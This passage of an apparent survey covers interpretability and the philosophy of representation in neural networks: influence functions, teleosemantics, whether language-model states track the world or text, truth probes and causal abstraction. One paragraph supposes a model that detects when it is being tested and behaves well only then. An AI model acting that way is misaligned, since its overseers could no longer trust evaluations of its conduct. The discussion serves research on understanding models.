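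Before these changes, most gradient methods did worse than BM25, a standard search method that compares words. Each invented function had a unique name to search for, so this result doesn't show that word search is generally better at finding causes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found that on ordinary fine-tuning data, BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. BM25 is still a useful baseline, because a compute-intensive attribution method that returns the same examples has provided little evidence beyond shared wording.

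### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Nobody can store or invert a matrix that large, so researchers approximate it. The crudest approach ignores curvature and compares gradients. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the curvature one layer at a time.

Even with an exact Hessian, the estimate could still be wrong, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, with upward curvature in every direction, which is rarely true of large networks. The usual fix, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature. A constant of 0.001, the value that Kowal and colleagues used, makes almost no difference in a direction with a curvature of 1, but in a direction with a curvature of 0.001 it halves the estimated movement, from 1,000 times the gradient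 to 500 times. If a feature depends on many such flat directions, the examples ranked as most influential may depend on the researcher's choice of constant.

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods for ranking training documents by how much they mattered, using 35 fine-tuned models and 1,000 training documents for each. Methods that used different kinds of information (gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words) agreed little. Even among the gradient methods, rankings with and without a Hessian had almost no correlation on average. But for a given test question, once the researchers had fitted how the two rankings were related, they could often use one to predict which of two documents the other would place higher. Possibly one ranking was roughly the reverse of the other for some questions, so that positive and negative correlations cancelled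 out in the average. When tracing a feature, such a reversal would mix up the examples that strengthened it with those that weakened it.

Researchers also compare influence methods with retraining, because methods can agree and still be wrong. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a common test that uses 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data. A method predicts each model's loss on a test passage by adding up the influences of the examples in that model's half. The researcher then checks whether the predictions rank the models in order of their actual losses. This tests the scores on large changes to the data, which is more useful than checking a single removal, but a method can rank the models well and still score individual examples wrongly.

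### Causes spread over many examples

Suppose that 50 documents state the same fact, and that any ten would be enough for the model to learn it. If influence is measured by removing one document at a time, each document has an influence of zero, because the other 49 are enough. Adding up these influences would wrongly suggest that none of the documents mattered, even though the model would not learn the fact if all 50 were removed.

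Most features are probably caused by large groups of examples like this, since a network may see millions of dogs. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. The averaging over tokens described above caused part of this decline, but removing a single example is also the wrong experiment when the cause is a large group.

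A researcher can instead remove groups of similar examples. Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the autoencoder features they activated. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the model's behaviour more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. But the researcher has to decide how to group the examples, and a cause spread across several groups will still be hard to find.

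Retraining doesn't always confirm an influence ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to have most encouraged or discouraged four models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better.

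Repeating the experiment on refusals of dangerous requests produced the same contrast. The original model scored 84.1% on one safety test. Deleting the training examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 82.5%, and so did deleting those that supposedly discouraged it. Rewriting the answers to comply with the requests lowered the score to 41.6% for the first group, 58.4% for the second, and 63.1% for random examples.

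Luo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Kowal and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour by removing examples. One likely reason is that half of the examples in Kowal and colleagues' datasets were bad, and much larger shares of the data were removed. Luo and colleagues changed a small part of an ordinary dataset, where the remaining examples could teach the same behaviour. Rewriting an answer also teaches the model something new, so its success shows that the example is a good place to intervene, not that the original answer caused the behaviour.

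### What would change a feature, and what it represents

Even a perfect influence score wouldn't show what a feature represents. Photographs of cats labelled "cat" may sharpen a network's dog feature more than another photograph of a terrier would, because the network learns from them to distinguish cats from dogs. Removing the cat photographs from the training data would change the dog feature, even though that feature doesn't represent cats.

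In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three kinds of influence function could find the training sentences that taught language models a certain grammatical pattern or fact. To check that the models learned it from those sentences, they trained models with and without them. The examples with the highest scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. How often they did depended on what the model was learning, the model's size and the method.

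A model can learn a pattern that never occurs in its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned to handle such phrases by generalising from related ones. If a feature represented this pattern, a label based on its most influential training examples would describe the related phrases instead.

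Examples with negative influence can be as informative as those with positive influence. Luo and colleagues found that the examples at both ends of their ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions. Some of these questions were answered with an acknowledgement that they had no answer, and others were answered as if they had one. The common subject is easier to see in both groups together than in only the examples that strengthen the behaviour.

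Attribution also identifies whole examples, not the properties of those examples that mattered. If all the training dogs wore collars, as in the earlier example, the same photographs would have a high influence whether the feature represented dogs or collars. Sindlinger and colleagues partly address this by comparing two test inputs that differ only in the property of interest. For each training example, they calculate

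ΔI(z) = I(z, with the property) − I(z, without it).

For the dog feature, the researcher could use photographs of the same dog with and without its collar. Training examples that affect the feature's response to both equally would cancel out, leaving those that affect its response to the collar. A more direct test is to paint out the collars in the training photographs and train the network again. If the new network has a similar feature, collars weren't necessary for it to develop. But the original network may still have relied on collars because they were there, so this test doesn't settle what the original feature represents. The answer also depends on whether a feature's content comes from what training selected it to track, which the next section discusses.

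## What training selected a state to track: the world or text

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier animals living longer and having more offspring when their hearts pumped well. Since a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say that something is wrong with it.

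According to teleosemantics, a state represents whatever selection or learning shaped it to track. Suppose horses activate a state in an animal's brain, and animals have this state because it helped their ancestors avoid horses' hooves. The state then has the function of tracking horses. If a cow at night activates it, the state has failed at its function, just as a stopped heart has failed to pump blood. The activation is therefore an error, and cows are not part of what the state represents. This gives teleosemantics a standard of error that theories based on mutual information lack, as Petersen notes in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*.

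The same reasoning would apply to a network's horse feature. Cows may have activated the feature thousands of times during training, but if those activations increased the network's error, they don't help explain why the network has the feature, so they were mistakes. Under Dretske's strict rule, even a few such activations would have stopped the feature from meaning "horse".

### Producing a state and using it

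Teleosemanticists disagree about whose function matters. In the standard example, a small dark thing flying past activates a state in a frog's brain, and that state makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Martinez uses this example to compare the theories of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander.

Millikan looks at the part of the frog that uses the state. Striking with the tongue helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious, so the state means roughly "food". Neander looks at the part that produces the state. The visual system's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents those. If someone flicks a dark pellet past the frog, the state misrepresents the pellet on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

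Neander's reason is that the frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to whether something is a bug. Martinez replies that what counts as the cause depends on the context, and that the scientists who studied these cells in 1959 described them as a system for detecting bugs.

Martinez also questions the inference from the function of a mechanism to the function of its product. An animal may have a mechanism for producing melatonin when it gets dark, but the melatonin's function may be just to make the animal sleepy, not to carry information about the time of day.

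In a network, the earlier layers produce a feature's activation and the later layers use it. Suppose a network learns to predict whether people can ride the animal in a photograph, and horses are the only rideable animals in its training set. Neander's theory implies that the resulting feature represents the look of a horse, since the earlier layers learned to detect that look. Millikan's theory implies that it represents something closer to "rideable animal", since detecting rideable animals made the feature useful to the later layers. If a camel activated the feature, that would be an error under Neander's theory but not under Millikan's.

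### What counts as selection in gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a single network. If selection requires a population of competitors, then gradient descent doesn't select anything, and teleosemantics can't use it to determine what the network's states represent.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat training as a kind of artificial selection, because weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to last, just as traits that increase fitness are. They note one crucial difference: gradient descent updates, unlike mutations, are not random.

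Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection can work without a population, on any system whose features vary, some of whose states last longer than others, and which changes gradually enough for improvements to build up. One example is a single lock, which never reproduces, with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to reach a particular phrase by chance. If each correct letter stays fixed, it takes about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found in order.

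Arthur thinks neural networks meet the same conditions. Random batches of training data make the weights vary. Weights far from the best values have large gradients and soon change, while weights close to them change little. A low learning rate keeps each version of the network similar to the last.

Arthur answers the point about random mutation by comparing training to selective breeding, which people guide. The comparison is imperfect, because breeders choose among random variations, whereas gradient descent calculates which change to make. A network's starting weights do vary randomly, though, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes them as a large pool of patterns, from which training amplifies the useful ones.

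Where the variation comes from may not matter for teleosemantics. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory several of these papers use, counts three processes as sources of function: natural selection, contributing to a system's own survival, and learning from feedback. In each case, a disposition lasts because of the results it had.

We can see how this works for one unit by writing out the update to a weight w that leads into it:

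change in w = −η × (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂w).

Here, η is the learning rate, L is the loss on a training example, and a is the unit's activation. If a higher activation would have lowered the loss, ∂L/∂a is negative and the update strengthens the unit's response to that example; if it would have raised the loss, the update weakens the response. So training selected a unit for tracking horses if its responses to horses lowered the loss and the resulting updates produced its present pattern of activity.

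Some features may have no history of selection. A feature could come from the random starting weights and survive because it did no harm, or develop as a side effect of changes that helped something else. Arthur warns that a plausible story about selection can still be false, and mentions evidence that some complex machinery in cells arose through neutral changes. A researcher therefore has to show that a feature's activity reduced the loss during training, rather than infer it from the feature's existence.

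### From an event to an activation

A language model learns about events through a long causal chain. An event affects what people believe, their beliefs affect what they write, software splits the text into tokens, and the tokens produce activations. The distality problem is especially important here because the links often disagree:

| Statement | Is it true? | Do most people who write it believe it? | Is it common in text? |
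|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes (suppose) | Yes |
| Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street | No | No | Yes |
| 48,713 + 25,961 = 74,674 | Yes | Almost nobody has written it | No |

Suppose that 80% of the passages that discuss whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon say it is, and 20% say it isn't. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, rewards the model for predicting the next token. If the model predicts "visible" with a probability of 80%, its average loss is 0.72 bits. If it gives the true answer, that the wall isn't visible, a probability of 99%, its average loss is 5.3 bits. Pretraining would therefore push the model's output strongly towards what people write.

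The model could still have an internal state that tracks the truth. Suppose that every passage denying the myth comes from a science book and every other passage comes from elsewhere. A model could then reduce its loss to zero by tracking the truth, popular opinion and the kind of book it was reading. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that tracking truth is useful in so many contexts that we should take seriously the possibility that language models do it. But in this example, a state that tracked what science books say would reduce the loss just as well.

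*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes what is true from what people write, using a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. The model's answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. The model and its answer are the same in both cases, so we have to know the task to say whether the model has made a mistake. The paper uses the training history to decide what that task is.

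### The argument for text

The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies teleosemantics to language models and concludes that they don't represent the world. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words appear together. According to the paper, fine-tuning, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, redirects those states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of the model's answers.

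We can reconstruct the case for the claim about pretraining using the idea of screening off. Let U be the update that training makes after a passage. For given weights,

P(U | passage and event) = P(U | passage).

If the facts had been different but people had written exactly the same text, pretraining would have produced the same network. By contrast, flies themselves affected which frogs survived, because a fly and a pellet may produce the same image on a frog's retina, but only the fly feeds the frog.

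Fine-tuning can add human judgement to the causal chain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. A rater who believes the myth about the Great Wall will prefer the false answer. Because the training updates depend on raters' judgements, the same reasoning suggests they select for states that track what raters believe.

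Other papers reach similar conclusions but disagree about which link in the chain the states represent. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes what models learn as patterns in how people describe the world. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers define. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees a connection with the facts.

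Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection, but objects that it selects for producing suitable language and that the model's only contact with the world is through human raters. Frogs whose detectors misfired went hungry, whereas a language model does not itself suffer the consequences when its states misfire. Cojocariu thinks that direct contact between an organism and what it represents was always an assumption of teleosemantics, but that nobody had to state it before language models existed.

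### The argument for the world

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the opposite view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, published in 2026). They hold that a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and was selected because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

Some argue that an indirect causal chain is enough for a state to carry information about the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium rather than about what they have heard. In the same way, text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it.

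*The Vector Grounding Problem* bases its argument about selection mainly on fine-tuning. If developers reward a model for accurate answers, then states that help it give true answers survive because they carry information about the facts. The 2023 version distinguishes a model's proximate function, predicting tokens, from the ultimate functions that this serves, such as answering truthfully. The paper on structural correspondences agrees that pretraining and fine-tuning select for different things. Pretraining would not penalize a likely continuation for being false, whereas fine-tuning can select against an answer because it is false.

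The reply that raters reward only what they believe proves too much, because teachers also correct pupils according to their own beliefs, some of which are false. If this were enough to make a state represent someone's beliefs, much of what children learn at school would be about their teachers' opinions. Cojocariu could answer that children also have direct contact with the world, and learn the word "hot", for example, partly from being burned. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why a child's thoughts about uranium, which no such contact corrects, are about uranium.

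The screening argument is also weaker when training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a model is rewarded only when its program passes a set of tests, the reward depends on what the program does, even if every programmer expected it to fail. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success. These models are closer to the frog, since some of their states last because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way.

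The 2023 paper argues that CLIP doesn't represent the world, despite being trained on images, because its training rewards correct matches between pictures and captions without checking either against the facts. On this account, a chatbot that has only processed text might represent dogs even though CLIP doesn't. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

Critics of the text view also question whether causal history alone is enough for reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) doubts that a lack of direct perception settles whether a state tracks the world or text, but warns that reference looks too thin if it is only a causal chain from a token back through the training data to an object.

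The states may instead represent neither the world nor text. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) distinguishes three things: natural information, as in tree rings; statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data; and states that a system uses according to what they are about. Wu argues that teleosemantics can explain what a state of the third kind represents, but that it presupposes the system has such states. If Wu is right, a selection history alone can't show that a network's statistical encodings represent anything.

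### Experiments on place, colour and board games

Language models' activations correspond to the world in several ways. The paper on structural correspondences describes how Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' activations. In another study, words for similar colours produced similar activations, a modest but statistically significant effect. The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites a comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. A linear map could convert one kind of model's representations into the other's fairly well, and larger models' representations were more alike.

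Similarities between models can arise by chance. Landau and Keren report a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of spurious correlations between activations and other properties grows with a model's size. When they corrected for this, many of the similarities that others had found between large models disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained.

An internal state may correspond to the world only as a side effect of corresponding to text. If people tend to mention nearby cities together, a model that tracks which cities appear together will contain a rough map of where they are. The researcher therefore has to find out whether the model uses the map and whether the model's success depends on the map being accurate.

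Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models name a country's capital by adding a particular vector to their activations. When they took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. This is evidence that the relation between the vectors affects the output, but that relation could be between countries and their capitals or between words that often appear together.

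Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a map of the world in two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe to find how the activations encoded latitude and longitude, then moved the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped slightly.

According to the paper on structural correspondences, this experiment has two gaps. Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, but pretraining rewards probable answers. They also changed only the match with the real map, not the match with patterns in text. To compare the two, a researcher needs cases where they differ. For example, the city people mention most often with Australia is probably Sydney, not the capital, Canberra, and with Nigeria it is probably Lagos, not Abuja. The researcher would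 adjust a layer to match the real capitals more closely, then to match the most frequently mentioned cities, and compare how much each change improves the model's predictions. If matching the real capitals helps more, even when success is measured by text prediction, the model is using information about capitals.

The board game Othello provides some of the best evidence that predicting text can produce a model of something other than text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the network developed an internal representation of the board, and that changing this representation changed the moves it predicted. The lists never describe the board, so the network couldn't have learned its layout from descriptions. Goldstein and Levinstein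 conclude that the network's internal states represent the game.

But the moves and the rules completely determine the board, so a defender of the text view can say that the states represent a complicated property of the list of moves. We can't tell from normal games which view is right, because the list matches the discs on the table. If someone writes down a move incorrectly, the network's board will match the list instead of the discs. The states are then wrong if they represent the table but right if they represent the list. The network would make the same predictions either way, so the experiment leaves open the question of what its training selected for.

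### Controls for truth probes

A probe for truth faces the same difficulty as a map, because true statements are usually more common in text than false ones. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 statements:

| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 statements, 900 of which are either common and true or uncommon and false. A probe that detects only whether a statement is common will classify those 900 correctly, which looks like 90% accuracy at detecting truth. If the researcher instead uses 250 statements of each kind (common and true, common and false, uncommon and true, uncommon and false), its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. A probe that detects truth should do equally well on both sets.

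The researcher should also vary the wording. If every false statement in the set contains "not", a probe can do well by detecting that word. Adding true statements with "not" and false ones without it would reveal this. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) uses linear probes with controls to study belief-like states in language models.

A balanced test still can't separate truth from informed opinion. A probe that rejects the myth about the Great Wall may be detecting what science books say. It would help to test statements that experts believed and found to be false only after the training data ended. But a model with no evidence against such a statement will probably treat it as true, whether its states track the world or expert opinion. The most useful cases are therefore those where the evidence was available but nobody had drawn the conclusion. The sum in the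 earlier table is a simple example. If a state correctly marks thousands of new sums as true or false, it must be tracking more than what people have written.

Teleosemantics also requires that the information helped during training, which a probe on the finished model can't show. A researcher could run the balanced test at several checkpoints and check whether removing the truth direction at each one raises the training loss. If it never does, pretraining probably didn't select the direction for tracking truth.

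### Swampman and identical networks

If content depends on history, two identical systems can represent different things. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, would behave just like the original. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on classical teleosemantics his states have no content, even when he sees a horse and shouts "horse!"

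Many people find this hard to believe. Landau and Keren describe Shea's reply, which accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but holds that they begin to acquire some once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure.

A random number generator could in principle produce the exact weights of a trained network. For a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, this would be about as likely as predicting 112 billion coin tosses correctly. The randomly generated network would answer every question as the trained one does, but its features would have no selection history. Shea's reply is less helpful here, because developers often use a network without updating its weights again, so it might never learn from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in 2023 that a model can also learn temporarily from examples in its prompt, acquiring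 functions that last only while it processes those examples.

A less extreme version could easily occur. Suppose developers make two copies of a pretrained model and fine-tune one of them for accuracy. One feature helps the fine-tuned copy give true answers, and fine-tuning leaves that feature and everything leading into it unchanged, so it is active on exactly the same inputs in both copies. But if surviving fine-tuning gave the feature a new function, it represents a fact about the world in the fine-tuned copy and a pattern in text in the other, and no test of what activates it could reveal the difference.

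A teleosemanticist can accept this result. If a locksmith cuts a key for a door, and a scrap of metal happens to have the same shape, both will open the door, but only the key has the function of opening it. On this view, a state's history provides a standard for saying when the state has gone wrong, and isn't supposed to predict what the state will do. For a researcher who wants to predict a network's behaviour, the two copies of the feature differ only in how later layers use them.

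### Functions without a history

On some theories, what a state represents doesn't depend on its past. Chalmers proposes working out a system's beliefs and goals from the physical facts about it, and thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching a different one. If only present facts count, an exact duplicate of a system would represent the same things as the original, however the duplicate came to exist.

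In the simplest account of function without history, a part's function is whatever it currently contributes to the system. This makes failure hard to explain. If a horse feature starts to respond to cows, we could just say that its contribution has changed.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to base a standard of failure on people's intentions. "Etiological" functions are those that come from a causal history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for a purpose. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if developers trained it only to predict text. An internal state has the function of tracking horses if it helps the chatbot answer questions by tracking horses.

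Engineers don't know what most states in a network do, but the paper argues that their intentions can still give those states functions. Its example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracks. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and the minerals had the function of forming the structures because this served that purpose.

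The paper's main argument is that deployment functions suit interpretability better than historical ones. Researchers usually want to know why a model succeeds or fails at the task people use it for now, which may differ from what its training rewarded. This account also avoids the problem of identical networks, since two copies that people use for the same purpose have the same functions.

If the user, rather than training, determines what a state represents, the same state might represent facts when one company uses the model to answer questions and what a character would say when another uses it to write novels. This may be acceptable for a tool, since one person can use a stone as a hammer and another can use it as a doorstop.

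States that work against the purpose of the deployment are a more serious problem for the deployment account. Suppose a model has learned to detect when it is being tested, and behaves well only then. The state that detects tests doesn't help the model do what its users want, so it has no deployment function, and on this account it would not represent tests. On the historical account, it can represent tests if training rewarded the model for behaving differently during them, because training would then have selected the state for tracking tests. Showing this would require evidence from the training run, which the deployment account was meant to make unnecessary.

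## Testing a reading by what the state does

Two states can have the same causes but differ in what they do. Suppose a computer uses a camera to find an object, stores the object's position in memory, and uses the stored position to guide a robot arm to it. Light from the object reaches the camera, but it also hits the computer's case, exciting electrons and breaking chemical bonds. If we moved the object many times and examined the case closely enough each time, we would find that the case carries information about the object's position, just as the memory does.

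Only the memory affects what the computer does. If someone changes the stored position, the arm reaches for the wrong place, but disturbing the electrons in the case makes no difference. The traces in the case are also much harder to read, but the important difference is whether the computer uses them. It wouldn't use even a clear picture of the object recorded on photographic film taped to the case.

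The label for a feature in a neural network could correctly describe the inputs that activate the feature, even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether later layers use the feature, a researcher has to change it and see what happens.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, but many of their theories share three requirements. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these into tests for neural networks:

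1. **Information.** The network's activations carry information about a property of the input.
2. **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property.

The computer's case meets the first requirement but not the second. It can't mislead the computer either, because the computer never consults it.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe and checks it on new inputs. The probe's average loss also gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

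mutual information ≥ uncertainty about the property − the probe's loss.

If half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, the uncertainty about whether a subject is plural is 1 bit. If a probe predicts this from the activations with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, the researcher removes that information by changing the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that the missing information explains. For example, suppose a language model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the model loses the information about whether the subject is plural, the probabilities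 should move towards 50% each. A change to 99% "was" would also be a worse prediction, but it would suggest that the researcher had disturbed information about tense instead.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with an input that the network gets wrong and corrects the suspected error in the network's internal state. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

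Whether an output is better or worse depends on the task, which Harding lets the researcher specify. A teleosemanticist would instead look for the task in the network's history.

### A worked example

The network and all the numbers in this example are invented. The network chooses a verb to follow a subject, and one of its layers has three units:

- Unit 1 is +2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one.
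- Unit 2 carries the same information, but no later layer uses it.
- Unit 3 is +2 for the past tense and −2 for the present.

The later layers calculate the probability of a plural verb as 1 / (1 + e^(−2.3 × unit 1)), and the probability of the past tense in the same way from unit 3. For "the man with the children" in the present tense, all three units are −2.

| Change to the layer | is | are | was | were |
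|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Set unit 2 to zero | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Set unit 1 to zero | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Set all three units to zero | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A probe could read perfectly from either unit 1 or unit 2 whether the subject is singular or plural. But removing this information from unit 2 has no effect, so the network doesn't use it there. Removing it from unit 1 reduces the choice between singular and plural to chance without affecting the tense, so the network uses unit 1 to make that choice. Setting all three units to zero does the most damage but is the least informative test, because it removes everything at once.

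The subject of "the keys to the cabinet" is plural, but suppose "cabinet" pulls unit 1 down to −1, while unit 2 correctly stays at +2. The network gives "is" a probability of 90% and "are" 9%. Setting unit 1 to +2 raises the probability of "are" to 98%, so unit 1 misrepresented the subject as singular. A researcher who had trained a probe on unit 2 would have concluded that the network had the right information and been unable to explain the mistake. If unit 1 had already been correct, setting it to +2 would have changed nothing, and the fault would have been in a later layer.

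Real networks are harder to test because a researcher doesn't know how the later layers read the information. Harding suggests training several probes as stand-ins for the different ways those layers might read it and checking that the change works on all of them. Otherwise, the researcher may remove only the part that one probe reads and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

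No one can check every other property that a change might disturb. One safeguard is to compare the change with random changes of the same size. Harding thinks that if even careful tests can't separate two properties, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

Networks may also have backups. If the later layers could switch to unit 2 whenever unit 1 was missing, removing either unit alone would have no effect, even though the network needed at least one of them. The researcher would have to remove both to see that the network depended on them.

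### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a more detailed claim, that a state plays a particular part in an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to decide whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. A simple algorithm for this has three steps:

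1. Check whether the shapes match.
2. Check whether the faces match.
3. Answer "yes" if the first two results are the same, and "no" otherwise.

Suppose a researcher thinks a state in a network holds the result of step 2 of an algorithm. To test this, they run the network on one input, save the state, and insert it into a run on another input. They then check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give if its step 2 result were swapped in the same way.

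For example, the first input has two squares, a smiling face and a frowning face, so the correct answer is "no". The second has a circle, a triangle and two frowning faces. Under the algorithm, copying the state from the second run into the first should change the answer to "yes", because both pairs would then count as matching. If the state only recorded that the second face was frowning, the swap would change nothing, since that is true of both inputs.

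We can write the general requirement as

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i),

where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. In practice, a researcher tests many swaps and reports how often the two sides agree.

A state can span several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network with two neurons that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero only when x₁ and x₂ match. Neither neuron can detect a match by itself, since the first, for example, is also zero when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. In a network trained on the matching task, an earlier study found no groups of neurons that fit the algorithm. The algorithm fit once the researchers rotated the activation space, so the network stored its intermediate results along directions that spanned several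 neurons.

A list of activating inputs might show that a state is active whenever the faces match. Swapping the state also shows that the network uses it as the answer to one question and combines it with the answer to another. This result leads to predictions about new inputs. If the network can distinguish an up arrow from a down arrow, the same state should indicate whether two arrows match. If it doesn't, the state represents at best "same facial expression" rather than "same" in general.

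Geiger and colleagues think accounts of a network should be judged by such predictions. Swaps alone can't show which account is better, because Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any network can count as running any algorithm if the translation between the two is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues accept this result, but argue that a contrived translation is unlikely to predict what the network will do next. They cite work in which locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict whether a model could handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

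The method has to assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. Geiger and colleagues assume that the network's inputs stand for shapes and faces and that its output means "yes" or "no", then work out the content of the states in between. If the inputs stood for patterns of pixels instead, the middle state would mean something like "these two patterns are of the same kind". Every swap would have the same result under either reading, so causal abstraction doesn't solve the distality problem.

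The disjunction problem also returns. Suppose the network treats one particular pair of different faces as matching. We could say that it runs the simple algorithm and made an error, or that it runs a more complicated algorithm with this exception built in and made no error. The second algorithm fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues give two possible reasons to prefer the first, both of which depend on more than the swaps. The first algorithm is simpler, so it may predict new cases better. A larger system containing the network may also treat the response as an error and tend to correct it.

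### What features read and what they write

A sparse autoencoder's encoder weights determine what switches a feature on, and its decoder weights determine what the feature adds to the reconstruction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study both from the weights, without running any text through the model. They compare the encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens to see which tokens the feature recognises, and the decoder weights with the model's unembedding matrix to see which output tokens the feature makes more likely.

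Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling, had similar vectors in the model, and stood out clearly from the other tokens. By this standard, an average of 24% of features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B had a clear meaning on the output side. These figures depend on cutoffs that they set using a single layer of each model. The pattern across layers was more robust, with the highest shares in the first and last layers of both models.

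In the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features responded to a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none promoted a coherent group of output tokens. After the first third of the model, almost no features had a clear meaning on the input side. By the last layer, over half had a clear meaning on the output side.

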